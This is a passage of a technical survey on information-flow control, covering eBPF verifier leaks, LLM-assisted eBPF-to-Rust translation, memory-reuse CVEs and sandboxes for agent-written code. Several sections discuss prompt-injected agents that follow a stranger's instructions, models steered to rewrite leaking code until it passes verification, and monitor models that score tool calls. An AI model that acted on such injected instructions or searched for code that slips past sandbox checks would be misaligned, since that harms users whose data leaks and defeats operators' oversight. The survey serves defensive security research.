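A verifier can't try every pair of runs, but a method called self-composition reduces the comparison exactly to a property of one run of a larger program. That program joins the original to a copy of itself with all the variables renamed. Noninterference then means that if the public variables of the two halves match when the larger program starts, they match when it ends. Clarkson and Schneider show that the same method works for any policy whose violations always show up in some fixed number of runs.

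Checking the doubled program can take too much computation. If the original has a thousand paths, the doubled program can have a million combinations of them. The eBPF verifier already reaches its processing limits on some safe programs when it follows their paths one at a time.

Label tracking takes much less computation than comparing two runs of a program. In Denning and Denning's method, the programmer gives every variable a fixed label, and the compiler goes through the program once. At each assignment, it joins the labels on the right-hand side and checks that the result may flow into the variable on the left. At each branch, it checks that the data in the condition may flow into every variable that the branch could change. This second check catches the program that copies x into y without assigning x to y. They prove that any program that passes is secure under their model.

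The drawback is that the method also rejects some harmless programs. Denning and Denning give a contrived example that copies z into y only if x is both 0 and not 0. The copy can never happen, but the method checks what the program text specifies without determining whether the program could ever do it. A more realistic example is a version of the payroll program that overwrites the pay grade with a zero before sending the record to Ben. Ben learns nothing, but the method still rejects the program because the record once held a pay grade and so must carry the restrictive label throughout.

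Better analysis can avoid rejecting many such programs, but not all. Denning and Denning point out that an exact checker would have to decide whether a program containing "if this computation halts, set y to 0" ever reaches the assignment. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm solves in general.

Tracking labels while the program runs avoids some of these rejections, because the tracker follows the path the program actually takes. But it can miss information revealed by the path not taken. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a resulting leak that researchers have known about since the 1970s. Whether the program changes one variable depends on a secret, and whether it changes a second variable depends on the first. A tracker that raises labels only when an assignment happens can finish with the secret's value in the second variable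 and a public label on it. The paper reports this problem in CaMeL, a well-known system for protecting AI agents. The standard repair is to halt the program whenever it tries to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. This closes the leak, but it also halts runs in which nobody would have read the variable.

Some much cruder rules also reject harmless programs in order to prevent leaks. The rule against writing to the network after reading a file keeps file contents out of network messages, but it also blocks a program that reads its settings from a file and then fetches a weather forecast. The verifier's old ban on uninitialized reads rejected programs that read a leftover byte and discarded it, but it also kept programs from passing on any leftover data that the verifier recognized as uninitialized. The ban was in effect a simple substitute for an information-flow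 check on one source of secrets.

### What the observer might see besides the output

All of these guarantees depend on what out(t) includes. If the observer can see something out(t) omits, a program can satisfy noninterference and still leak information.

A program can leak information through how long it takes to run. Suppose the payroll program sends Ben a correct record without the pay grade, but takes a second longer if the grade is above 5. Ben receives the same bytes either way, but he can tell from the delay whether the grade is above 5. Lampson called routes like this covert channels because nobody meant them to carry information. In one of his examples, a program alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use so that another program can read the pattern from the machine's speed. Denning excludes covert channels from the lattice model, and Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues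 exclude time and other side channels from theirs.

One can add time to out(t), but then any program whose running time depends on a secret fails the test, and most ordinary code has such a dependence somewhere. It is also hard to know whether the list of channels is complete. Lampson doubted that anyone would ever have a rigorous way to find them all in even a moderately complex system. He suggested that the operating system could slow a program down or generate extra disk activity to hide the pattern. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead settle for a limit on how much data a covert channel can carry.

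A program can also leak a secret through whether it finishes. If a program loops forever when a secret bit is 1 and prints "done" when it is 0, an observer who sees "done" knows the bit. Many information-flow systems allow this leak because they guarantee only termination-insensitive noninterference, which compares runs that both finish. A policy check that halts the program counts as not finishing, so the check can leak a bit by stopping one run and not the other. A single bit may be tolerable, but agents tend to retry after a failure. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's label tracking runs inside an ordinary retry loop that is not tracked. An attacker who can influence the retries could extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

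The third omission has already caused trouble for eBPF. Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and execute instructions along that path before the outcome is known, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results, but the discarded work still leaves traces, for instance in the cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. Another program can detect those traces by timing its own memory accesses. The family of attacks that exploit this, known as Spectre, became public in 2018.

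Kirzner and Morrison showed in 2021 that the verifier checked only the paths that a program could really take. It could therefore approve a memory access that was safe on all of those paths but unsafe on one that the processor entered after a wrong guess. An unprivileged user could load a program containing such an access and use it to read kernel memory.

At that time, Linux let ordinary users load some eBPF programs by default, but a process now normally needs special privileges to do so. The verifier has changed too, and *VeriFence* (Gerhorst, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) describes the changes as of Linux 6.5. The verifier now also simulates the paths a program could take after the processor guesses wrong. In some cases the kernel adds instructions that prevent speculation or make it harmless, and in others the verifier rejects the program.

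When Gerhorst and colleagues turned on the full defences for 364 compiled eBPF files from open-source projects, the verifier rejected 31% of them. It rejected 54% of the files that came from real applications rather than tests or examples. Their own design, VeriFence, inserts a barrier against speculation wherever the verifier finds an unsafe speculative path. With VeriFence, the verifier rejected none of the application programs.

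The security goals in this area are also narrower than confidentiality in general. Speculative noninterference, for example, requires only that speculation reveal nothing beyond what the program reveals in normal execution, so a program that openly outputs its residue can meet it. Gerhorst and colleagues explain that the kernel's defences protect the kernel from eBPF programs, but don't prevent other users of the machine from learning secrets that an eBPF program is handling.

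In Linux 6.5, the defences that can cause rejections are off by default for privileged programs, on the assumption that privileged users won't plant this kind of exploitable code on purpose. The same trust in the loader is used to justify allowing reads of leftover stack memory. Gerhorst and colleagues think the assumption is unrealistic because most developers don't know how to recognize such code, a compiler can introduce it without their knowledge, and someone who never loaded the program may be able to exploit it. They add that some eBPF programs are generated on the spot and never reviewed. They say it is an open question how many privileged programs contain such code.

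## What stops leftover data without tracking information flow

A sandbox can stop a program from publishing leftover data without an information-flow check. Such a check could also work, by labelling all memory the program has not written as secret. But the program has no use for leftover data, so the sandbox can erase it or block access to it without knowing what is secret or who will read the output. Leaks in tracing tools are therefore not enough to show that sandboxes need information-flow checks. That argument must also show that something worth protecting still gets out after the simpler remedies are in place.

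### Refusing to read unwritten memory, or clearing it first

The most direct remedy is the kernel's old rule of rejecting any program that could read a stack slot it has not written. The rule adds no run-time overhead, but it gives the verifier more work before a program is admitted (the reason for the 2023 exception) and rejects some harmless programs. It also works only if the verifier can determine which bytes a program has written, so it would probably have missed the partly filled text fields in bashreadline and offcputime.

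Clearing a record's memory before filling it keeps leftover data from leaking. If the record starts out as zeros, any part that the program and its helpers fail to fill is still zero when the record goes out. The developers of offcputime fixed its leak this way. Clearing also zeroes the padding, the unused bytes that a compiler puts between fields to align them, which can stay unwritten even when a programmer assigns every field.

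Clearing a whole eBPF stack takes 64 eight-byte writes. That is negligible for a program that runs once a minute, but some tracing programs run many thousands of times a second. Dasu and colleagues saw the effect of clearing when they timed their Rust translations against the C originals. The C version of tcpconnlat, which measures how long network connections take to open, clears its record every time it runs. It then checks whether it should report the event, and usually stops there. In the Rust version, the compiler had moved the clearing to after the check, and the program took only 44% as long. Clearing can therefore take up much of a small program's running time, but the program can avoid most of that by clearing a record only when it is going to use it.

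Neither remedy would have helped with filetop, which copied too much and so left no byte unwritten.

### Typed interfaces and the Heimdall translations

filetop leaked because C lets a programmer pass a copying function an address and a length separately, with nothing to tie the length to the object at that address. A typed interface removes the separate length. When a program publishes a value, the library works out the length from the value's type, and when it copies text, the function stops at the marker that ends the text. Stopping early leaves the rest of the destination unwritten, so the program must also clear the destination, or it will replace an over-read with residue.

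Heimdall's translations get these interfaces from Aya, a Rust library for eBPF. Rust's compiler also rejects programs that use a record before giving every field a value. But in code marked "unsafe", a programmer can work with raw addresses and lengths much as in C, and the language models often did this. Among 152 translations that Dasu and colleagues examined, ten called helpers through a raw interface or read text with a fixed length, and 21 ignored an indication that a helper might have failed. Some translations of slabratetop and gethostlatency reproduced the original leaks and still passed the kernel's verifier.

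Heimdall therefore uses eleven rules to search the Rust source for forbidden patterns after the translation has compiled and passed the verifier. One rule bans fixed-length reads of text, and another requires a program to handle a helper's errors. A third requires a program to clear or completely fill a ring-buffer record before publishing it, because a newly reserved record still contains old data from that part of the buffer. When a translation breaks a rule, the model gets an explanation and tries again. The rules are a hand-written list, so a new way of evading the typed interfaces could get past them.

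A translation can obey all the rules and still behave differently from the original. To check for this, Heimdall compares the two programs as bytecode, where differences between C and Rust as languages no longer matter. Its solver compares what the programs return, what they publish and what they leave in maps. When it finds a difference, a language model judges which program is at fault, and a wrong translation goes back for repair. If the solver establishes that no input makes the programs differ, Heimdall has proved that

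for all x and k: safe(x) ⟹ out_C(x) = out_R(x) and map_C(x, k) = map_R(x, k)

Here x is an input, including the initial contents of the maps, and k is any key. The term out consists of the return value and the published records. For each map the program uses, map(x, k) is what a lookup of k would find after the run. The condition safe(x) limits the claim to runs in which every helper call succeeds and all unwritten memory reads as zero.

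Dasu and colleagues obtained this proof for 109 of 115 programs. For three others they could prove only some of the entry points equivalent, and the last three were too large for the solver. They also gave 51 of the programs to ordinary coding agents without Heimdall. Every translation compiled, but only two to six, depending on the model, passed the verifier, the safety rules and the equivalence check. With Heimdall, the best model produced 50 translations that passed.

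Protection against leftover data comes from the Rust compiler and the pattern rules, not from the proof, which assumes that unwritten memory contains zeros. However, *BeePL* points out that nobody has proved that Rust's guarantees survive compilation to eBPF bytecode. Comparing bytecode would catch many compiler errors, but if the compiler dropped a necessary initialization, the checker would treat the unwritten bytes as zeros and miss the error. *BeePL* presents a language that rules out uninitialized access and has a partly machine-verified compiler.

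The proof also doesn't cover runs in which a helper fails, and it can't establish that the C program was correct. Where a bug affected ordinary runs, the researchers had to fix the C program before they could prove a correct translation equivalent to it. The result depends on Heimdall's model of how eBPF behaves, which the researchers tested fairly thoroughly. For instance, they made 119 small changes that altered programs' behavior, and the checker caught all of them.

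On average, the translated programs have 2.9 times as much bytecode as the originals. In timing tests of ten programs, all except tcpconnlat took between 1.09 and 1.89 times as long as the C versions. Translating a program costs only about three dollars and takes about 18 minutes.

Heimdall is for developers who want their programs to be correct. The kernel accepts bytecode from any source, so an author who wants to leak data can skip Heimdall. An operator could require source code and run the checks itself, but the sandbox can clear leftover data regardless of who wrote the program or how.

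### Clearing memory between users

Security evaluators have long required systems to clear storage before someone else uses it. The US Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1985, often called the Orange Book, named this requirement "object reuse". When a system gives storage to a new user or process, the new one must not be able to obtain any information that a previous one left there, even in encrypted form. The Common Criteria, the international standard that replaced the Orange Book, has a similar requirement called residual information protection, which designers can meet by making the old contents unavailable either when one user releases the storage or when the next one receives it.

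The rule applies when storage passes to someone with no right to its old contents. It doesn't settle the argument about eBPF, because the kernel's maintainers hold that a privileged tracing program could read kernel memory anyway. It applies much more clearly to a sandbox that runs one customer's code after another's.

WebAssembly, an instruction format for running untrusted code in browsers and on servers, requires a program's variables and memory to start at zero, except for any initial data the program supplies. A WebAssembly checker therefore needs no rule against reading unwritten memory. The guarantee covers only the start of each instance, or separate running copy of a program. A C program compiled to WebAssembly reuses parts of its memory as it runs, so it can still output data left over from its own earlier work. If one instance serves two customers in turn, it may reveal the first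 customer's data to the second.

The software that runs WebAssembly has to ensure that a program's new memory contains only zeros, and Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, has failed to do this twice. To start instances quickly, Wasmtime can keep a pool of memory slots and reuse them. OSV's *Wasmtime may have data leakage between instances in the pooling allocator* describes one of the failures, CVE-2022-39393. When an instance finished, Wasmtime erased its changes but kept the program's initial data in the slot, in case the next instance ran the same program. If the next instance ran a different program, Wasmtime could leave the old data where that program could read it. The flaw exposed data built into a program, such as an embedded key, but not data the program had received while running.

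INCIBE's *CVE-2022-39393* (2022) reports that the developers corrected the reuse logic in versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.2. It classifies the flaw as a failure to remove sensitive information before reuse. Operators who couldn't upgrade could turn off either the pool, which is off by default, or the feature that kept the initial data in place.

The same pool leaked again in a flaw that became public in April 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34988* (2026) explains that two parts of Wasmtime used different tests to decide whether a slot's memory protections needed resetting. In some unusual configurations, an instance could read what the previous one had left behind, this time including data from the previous instance's run. The developers released fixes in versions 36.0.7, 42.0.2 and 43.0.1. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that the developers found the flaw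 during a three-week search with language models, which turned up 11 security problems. Both Wasmtime flaws were in code that decides which parts of a reset to skip to save time.

An information-flow check on the WebAssembly program would not have helped in either case. It would normally rely on WebAssembly's guarantee that fresh memory contains zeros, so it would treat the previous customer's data as harmless constants.

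Graphics processors (GPUs), which also run language models, have had a more widespread problem. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), from the security firm Trail of Bits, reported that some GPUs did not clear local memory, a small, fast working area, between programs. On one large AMD card, this memory totals about 5 MB. The researchers used the leftover data to reconstruct a chatbot's replies to another user of the same machine, even when the two programs ran in separate containers. They found the flaw on devices from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, and Google found it on some from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices did not have it.

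Each maker fixed it separately:

- Apple put fixes in its A17 and M3 processors. An M2 laptop still had the flaw when the researchers retested it in January 2024.
- Qualcomm issued a firmware update that covered some devices.
- Imagination fixed it in a driver release in December 2023.
- AMD added a mode that stops programs from sharing the GPU at the same time and clears it between them. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* says that the company began releasing it in May 2024. It slows down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once, and it stays off unless an administrator turns it on.

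Some AMD drivers already cleared local memory, but as a separate job after each program, so another program could run before the clearing did. Trail of Bits concluded that the program and the clearing must run as one step that nothing can interrupt. Users could instead clear the memory at the end of their own GPU programs, but a compiler may remove those instructions because nothing in the program reads the memory afterwards. The compiler is less likely to remove clearing done before use, since the program later reads the cleared memory.

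Clearing also has to cover every kind of storage. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* concerns picture data left in a GPU's registers, and AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* concerns data left in the GPU's much larger global memory. WebGPU, which lets web pages use the GPU, initializes local memory itself. The Trail of Bits researchers read only zeros through it, even on devices that leaked in other ways, but they note that its memory checks slow programs considerably.

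These failures are a reason to clear memory more carefully, and perhaps to give each customer a separate machine. They don't support adding information-flow checks, because those checks would depend on the same clearing.

### Secrets the program was allowed to read

Dasu and colleagues also tested Heimdall on 34 small programs, 16 of which contained a bug they had planted. Heimdall found 13 of the bugs and raised no false alarms. One of the three it missed was a leak. The program built a record with a public part and a private part that held kernel addresses. It was supposed to publish only the public part, but it gave a length that covered both parts. The language model translated this into a Rust program that published the whole record as a single typed value.

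That translation passed every check because the program had written every byte it sent, the length matched the type, and the Rust version did exactly what the C version did. Clearing the record first would not have prevented the leak, because the program stored the addresses there afterwards. To catch the leak, a checker would have needed a rule that the private part of the record must not be sent.

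The pay grade leaked to Ben, the receptionist, in the same way. Initialization checks, clearing and typed interfaces control which bytes a program can pick up by accident, but none restricts where the program may send a secret it needs for its work. The argument for information-flow checks therefore needs a further premise, that a sandbox's programs handle such secrets and that some of the people or systems receiving their output must not learn them.

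## How far the kernel case applies to sandboxes for agent-written code

The argument from eBPF to agents is an argument by analogy with four premises:

1. A program can pass a verifier and still leak data.
2. Some sandboxes for agent-written code rely on checks like the verifier's.
3. The code in those sandboxes handles secrets and has a way to send them out.
4. No other layer of the sandbox stops the leak.

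If all four premises hold for a particular sandbox, its operator needs some control over where data goes after the code reads it. Each premise can fail separately, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Model-written programs that pass the verifier

People wrote the tracing tools that leaked information. The most direct evidence about code written by language models comes from a test in which Dasu and colleagues had ordinary coding agents translate 51 programs. For each of four models, they counted how many translations the kernel's verifier accepted and how many followed Heimdall's safety rules. They then repeated the test with agents that received Heimdall's feedback.

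| Model | Passed the verifier, no feedback | Followed the rules, no feedback | Followed the rules, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 of 51 | 21 of 51 | 50 of 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 of 51 | 18 of 51 | 50 of 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 of 51 | 23 of 51 | 44 of 51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 of 51 | 19 of 51 | 45 of 51 |

When the models received no feedback, the verifier accepted 171 of their 204 translations, but only 81 followed the rules. Every model produced programs that passed the verifier but bypassed the typed interface. These programs included the translations of slabratetop and gethostlatency that kept the originals' leaks.

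Of the translations that Dasu and colleagues classed as safety failures, 73% declared a fixed setting, such as which process to trace, in a form that lets user space overwrite it. This puts the program's correctness at risk but does not expose secrets.

The models were also translating C programs, and an agent told to produce an equivalent program has some reason to keep an over-read from the original. The study did not test agents writing a tool from a description, which would be closer to ordinary agent work, or agents given text planted to make them leak. It therefore shows that models can write leaking programs that the verifier accepts, but not how often agents do so when working on their own tasks. The last column of the table is encouraging for automatic checks of any kind, since agents fixed most violations once they got an explanation of the rule they had broken.

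### Which agent sandboxes check code first

In a few research projects, the agent writes eBPF itself, so the kernel case applies directly. Sysman, Liargkovas and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write a policy for the page cache, the memory where Linux keeps recently used file data, in *Polymorph*. The policy has to compile and pass the verifier before the kernel will use it to decide which data to discard. On data not used to develop it, the policy gave 8.4% more throughput than Linux's standard one. *MorphSched* (2026) describes a similar system for schedulers, which decide which task a processor runs next. No person edited the code that system generated.

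These projects use similar checks, but they are weak examples of code that handles secrets. A cache policy mostly works with records of which pages a program has used, and it reports to a tuning program on the same machine. *AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) goes further by keeping the agent's code out of the kernel while the system runs. The kernel verifies a library of scheduling policies once, and the agent switches between them by writing a number.

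WebAssembly systems are a better test. *Beyond Static Endpoints* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPro, in which an agent writes one program to make a series of requests to web services instead of making them one at a time. This saves a lot of waiting because the model doesn't have to choose each request after seeing the last result. The agent writes the program in Rust. The server rewrites it into a restricted form without threads, unsafe memory operations or direct access to files and the network, then compiles it to WebAssembly and runs it in Wasmtime.

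A ToolPro program can reach the outside world only through a single function that calls a web service. Each call carries a label, READ or WRITE, which must match the label on the service. If a program fails halfway and the server reruns a repaired version, the labels let the server avoid making the same change twice.

The labels record whether a call changes something, but not who will see the data. In one test task, the program changes the visibility of a set of notes. In another, it uploads documents, reads their text, and creates follow-up notes in a different application. Even with every label correct, a program could do either task wrongly and put private text where more people can read it. Liu and colleagues guarantee the order of calls, protection against duplicate changes, and a safe fallback when a program fails, but they don't claim to protect confidentiality. A valid ToolPro program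 can therefore still leak data, as a valid eBPF program can.

Some working agents also use WebAssembly. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), IronClaw uses it for tools the agent calls directly, and gives them access only to a workspace folder and an approved list of web addresses. Other designs rely on a type checker. In *L3M* (2026), for example, a program cannot have effects it hasn't declared.

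A restricted interpreter is a language engine that gives a program only the functions an operator has chosen. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare sells one for running AI-generated code. The product has been in open beta since March 2026 (Cloudflare, *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta*, 2026). Varda, Pai and Gupta explain in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that each program runs in its own instance of V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. An instance starts in a few milliseconds, about 100 times faster than a container.

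V8 doesn't have to prove anything about what a program will do, because JavaScript gives the program no way to refer to memory outside its own objects, and the engine enforces this as the program runs. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors, the software that runs virtual machines. Cloudflare therefore adds other defences, including a scan for malicious patterns in the code.

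Most deployed products don't depend on inspecting code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls Docker containers the most common approach and also describes E2B, a service that runs an agent's code in a small virtual machine. OpenAI describes the container behind its Code Interpreter tool as "a fully sandboxed virtual machine". Anthropic runs its hosted equivalent in a container with no internet access, and Oracle does the same with its *Code Interpreter*.

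Sandboxing varies more among coding agents that run on people's own computers. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) compares the source code of eleven such agents as of July 2026. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI can use operating-system features to restrict access to files and the network, as can Claude Code if the user turns this on. OpenHands uses containers and similar environments. Five of the eleven, including Aider and OpenCode, have no built-in sandbox. *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a virtual-machine sandbox for macOS, concludes that most people run coding agents on their own machines with all the risk this implies.

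None of the eleven depends on a verifier for isolation, though some inspect an agent's commands. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mistral Vibe and OpenCode parse shell commands before running them. But parsing a command that runs a Python script reveals very little about the script. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), Codex has a second language model score the risk of each tool call from 0 to 100, and blocks calls that score above 80. Such a model may catch an obvious leak, but its score doesn't prove anything about all the ways a program could run.

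| Kind of sandbox | What the operator trusts | Check before the program runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBPF | the verifier and the rest of the kernel | memory access, types, termination | AI-written cache and scheduling policies |
| WebAssembly | the validator and the runtime | types and jumps | ToolPro, IronClaw |
| Typed language | the type checker and the compiler | types and declared effects | research prototypes |
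| Restricted interpreter | the language engine | no proof about behavior | Cloudflare's Dynamic Workers |
| Container or operating-system sandbox | the host's kernel | none needed | Codex, Claude Code |
| Virtual machine | the hypervisor | none needed | OpenAI's Code Interpreter, E2B |

The premise about similar checks is therefore true of some research systems and a few products, but not of the sandboxes most people use.

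### What WebAssembly's validation establishes

If one published claim is true, WebAssembly is an exception to all this. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a system for financial firms in which a proof checker must approve each action an agent takes. The agent's code runs in WebAssembly, which Rashie calls "a mathematically secure sandbox", citing a developer's blog post. Rashie gives three reasons: a program can see only its own block of memory, the record of which function called which is kept outside that block, and the program can't access files or the network unless the host allows it.

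WebAssembly has a formal definition, and a validator checks every program against its typing rules before the program runs. Each instruction must receive values of the types it expects, each jump must go to a permitted place in the same function, and every function or variable the program refers to must exist. But the validator doesn't establish that memory accesses stay in bounds. The runtime has to enforce that during execution, so the sandbox is only as secure as the runtime. Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime, has twice exposed one program's data to another.

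A WebAssembly program is also less protected from its own bugs than Rashie suggests. *WADE* (2026), a paper on detecting abnormal behavior in WebAssembly applications, notes that all of a program's memory is always readable and writable. A bug can therefore overwrite data that an ordinary program could have marked read-only. The separate call record does stop an attacker from overwriting the address a function will return to, but Rashie goes too far in saying that it makes hijacking a program's control flow "mathematically impossible." Programs often keep the number of a function to call later in ordinary memory, and an attacker who can change that number can make the program call a different function of the same type.

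Confidentiality depends mostly on which functions the host provides. Suppose a program may call a function that sends text to a weather service. The validator checks that the program passes arguments of the right type, but a customer's address and the name of a city are both bytes in memory, so the program could send either. If the host provided no function for sending data, the program could reveal information only through its result or a side effect such as timing. The operator's choice of functions would provide that protection, and validation would only ensure that the program couldn't bypass it.

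### Who steers the code, and who receives its output

eBPF's design depends on trust in whoever loads a program. *Agent-Warden* (2026), which uses eBPF to track which files an agent's processes touch, makes this assumption explicit. It treats the kernel, the verifier and the program that loads the monitor as trusted, and it does not regard the eBPF mechanisms as an absolute security boundary. With an agent, the user may be perfectly trustworthy while the code follows instructions from a stranger's invoice.

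This makes the argument for checking agents' code stronger in one respect. The maintainers' argument rests on the loader's privilege, so it doesn't cover the stranger, who has no right to the user's spreadsheet. The tracing tools leaked by accident, whereas a steered model could keep rewriting a program until it passed verification. *MorphSched* already uses automated search to find schedulers that fit within the verifier's limits. Its purpose is legitimate, but someone could use a similar search to look for a leaking program that satisfies a sandbox's rules.

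The readers of an agent's code output are also less predictable. An eBPF program reports to a tool that its loader chose, but an agent's program usually returns its result to the model, which may use it in a reply or in its next action. Varda and colleagues describe a program that fetches the last thousand messages from a chat room and returns only Alice's. If the filter is wrong, other people's messages reach the model, which may repeat them to someone who shouldn't see them.

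The model may also be able to send data in ways the code cannot. In Claude Code, for instance, the sandbox applies to shell commands, but Anthropic warns that the built-in file and web tools run outside it, so the sandbox's list of approved domains does not restrict the tool that fetches web pages. A secret that a script returns to the model could therefore leave through that tool, if the tool's own permission rules allow the request.

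The two cases differ in other respects. An eBPF program's stack may hold kernel addresses. A Python script in a newly created virtual machine has no such access to the host's kernel, and it should find no other customer's data. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends a separate sandbox for each session, because one that persists across users can carry material from one session into another. With separate, properly cleared sandboxes, the leak of leftover memory has no close counterpart. The other kind of leak, in which a program sends out a secret it had permission to read, can still occur.

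The operator of an agent sandbox can also withhold many secrets, whereas a tracing tool exists to export data from the kernel. Cloudflare, for example, lets customers add a password to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent's code never holds the password and can't leak it. This doesn't protect the documents the code has to work on. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns developers that agent-written code can access whatever files, credentials and network its environment makes available. Whether an agent's code handles secrets and can send them out therefore depends on how the operator sets up the sandbox.

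A single task can also involve several disclosures. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) discusses an assistant that prepares a report from company records, has another agent review it, and sends it to a client. If the assistant uses an outside service to process the records, it discloses them to that service before it sends any report. Each of these steps needs its own permission.

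### Whether another layer stops the leak

An eBPF program that writes to a map has already delivered its data to user space, and no further layer checks what it wrote. Agent sandboxes often have another layer. Anthropic argues that a sandbox must restrict both files and the network. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out files such as the user's login keys, and without file limits it could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

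If code has no network access and its result goes only to the person who supplied the data, no unauthorized reader receives anything, provided the restrictions work. So the premise that no other layer stops the leak is false for such a sandbox, even if the code is careless. Many tasks need more access. According to OpenAI's *Containers*, a developer can disable a container's network access or limit it to approved domains. An approved list controls where code can send data, but the code can still send the wrong data to an approved service. ToolPro's programs have no direct network access, yet they can copy text from one web service to another because their tasks include it.

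A container with an approved list of domains has the same gap as ToolPro, even though nothing verifies the code it runs. The argument for information-flow checks therefore depends on whether the code handles secrets and can send them to readers who must not learn them, not on whether the sandbox resembles the eBPF verifier. For the minority of sandboxes that do verify code, the kernel case adds a warning that passing verification doesn't mean a program keeps secrets confidential.

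## Information-flow checks made before the code runs

Before running code that handles secrets, a sandbox operator can check where the code could send them. This check adds nothing to the program's running time, and it covers branches that a particular run would skip, where run-time tracking can miss a leak. But someone has to decide in advance which data is secret and which outputs are safe, and the checker will reject some harmless programs.

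### The verifier's rule about kernel addresses

The eBPF verifier already makes one small information-flow check when it enforces its rule against exporting kernel addresses. A pointer keeps its type when the program copies it to another register or saves it on the stack, so the verifier can still recognize it if the program tries to store it in a map. The pointer type acts as a label that marks the value as secret, with pointers as the sources and maps as the sinks.

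A type is a poor label, though, because ordinary operations can remove it. The sum of two pointers counts as a scalar, but a label system would mark it as secret because both inputs were secret. The kernel's documentation describes a secure mode that avoids this problem by rejecting all pointer arithmetic in programs loaded by unprivileged users. The rule also misses addresses that were never typed as pointers, as in the bashreadline example.

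The rule also doesn't always apply. *BPFflow* (Dimobi, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the verifier accepted a test program that wrote the address of a kernel record to a map. The paper doesn't explain why, but the verifier may have accepted it because Linux relaxes the rule for privileged loaders, or because some helpers return addresses as plain numbers.

### BPFflow's labels for kernel data

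Dimobi and colleagues' own system, BPFflow, extends the idea to any data that an administrator considers sensitive. It is meant for an honest administrator who installs eBPF programs written by others, one of which may be malicious or may have been altered in transit. *Preventing Unintended Data Access* (Dimobi, 2025), the thesis behind the system, defines sensitive information as any data that a program is not explicitly authorized to access, so a field that one program may read can be sensitive for another.

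The main example comes from Pixie, a tool for monitoring containerized applications. One of its programs reads a process's start time and publishes it. Dimobi and colleagues changed only which fields the program reads, so that it published part of the process's credentials instead. Both versions pass the verifier and call the same helpers, so a rule that listed the permitted helpers could not distinguish them.

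BPFflow starts from a policy file that the administrator writes for each program or type of program. The policy labels each kernel data field `allow`, `sensitive` or `deny`. A program may read an `allow` field and use its value freely. It may read a `sensitive` field but not send the value out, and it may not read a `deny` field. Helpers get the same labels, and BPFflow denies anything that the policy doesn't list. The policy for Pixie, for example, allows the start time, marks the credentials as sensitive, and denies the helper that deletes map entries.

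The checker then works through the program's bytecode. It divides the program into blocks of instructions that always run in sequence, and works out which registers hold sensitive data at the end of each block from what they held at the start. When the program reads a field, the checker looks the field up in the policy and either rejects the program or labels the register accordingly. A copy of a sensitive value is also sensitive. Where two paths meet, the checker merges the register labels from both. To catch leaks through branches, it also marks as sensitive any value the program assigns in the blocks that follow a test of a sensitive value. BPFflow rejects the program if a sensitive value reaches an output that is untrusted under the policy.

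The altered Pixie program fails at that last step, when it tries to publish the credentials. The original passes because the start time carries no sensitive label. However, the example policy marks the general-purpose helper for reading kernel memory as sensitive, and the original program uses that helper to fetch the start time. The policy leaves unclear which label takes precedence, but presumably the start-time field's own label does, because BPFflow would otherwise reject the original program too.

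Dimobi and colleagues tested 14 programs, most of them written to misuse eBPF or to leak data. The kernel's verifier accepted 13 and rejected one for an out-of-bounds access. BPFflow rejected all 14. This result is less informative about flow tracking than it looks, because BPFflow can reject a program for several reasons. It rejected one for attaching to a place in the kernel that monitoring tools have no reason to use, and another for calling a helper that alters an application's memory. Simple lists of permitted attachment points and helpers would have caught both.

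Stopping even the altered Pixie program doesn't strictly require flow tracking. The original program doesn't need credentials, so a `deny` label on the credentials field would have stopped the altered version when it tried to read them. Tracking becomes necessary when a program has a good reason to read a secret but no right to export it, and the tests include few such cases.

The same caution applies to the results for the study's three real rootkits, programs that hide an attacker's presence or steal data from inside the system. One of them, pamspy, collects login credentials. BPFflow first rejected all three because no administrator had written a policy for them, and it would reject any harmless program without a policy for the same reason. Dimobi and colleagues then had the rootkits pose as monitoring tools under the general monitoring policy. BPFflow rejected them again because they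 used attachment points outside that policy. Even if the policy had permitted those attachment points, BPFflow would have rejected the rootkits for reading forbidden fields or trying to send sensitive data out.

The study provides no useful figure for false alarms. Dimobi and colleagues wrote the monitoring policy from the attachment points, fields and helpers that a set of harmless programs use, so those programs pass "by extension". Measuring false alarms would require testing the policy on harmless programs that were not used to write it. Some of the harmless programs came from libbpf-tools, the collection in which Dasu and colleagues found all five of their disclosures, so a program written for a harmless purpose can still disclose information.

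BPFflow's check takes 55 to 62 milliseconds when a program loads and adds no overhead afterwards. The prototype measured was written in Python and runs outside the kernel, and Dimobi and colleagues expect a version inside the verifier to be much faster. Writing the policies is probably a bigger burden, because an administrator has to know the kernel's data structures well enough to avoid permitting too much or breaking tools that people need. BPFflow also has no way yet to release a sensitive value deliberately, for example after the program has encrypted it, and it does not check for leaks through timing.

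### Whether BPFflow would catch leftover data

BPFflow as it stands would probably miss residue. Its policy covers two kinds of source, kernel data fields and helpers, and its rule denying anything unlisted applies only to those. A stack slot that the program never wrote is neither, so it carries no label, and a record that includes it would pass the check.

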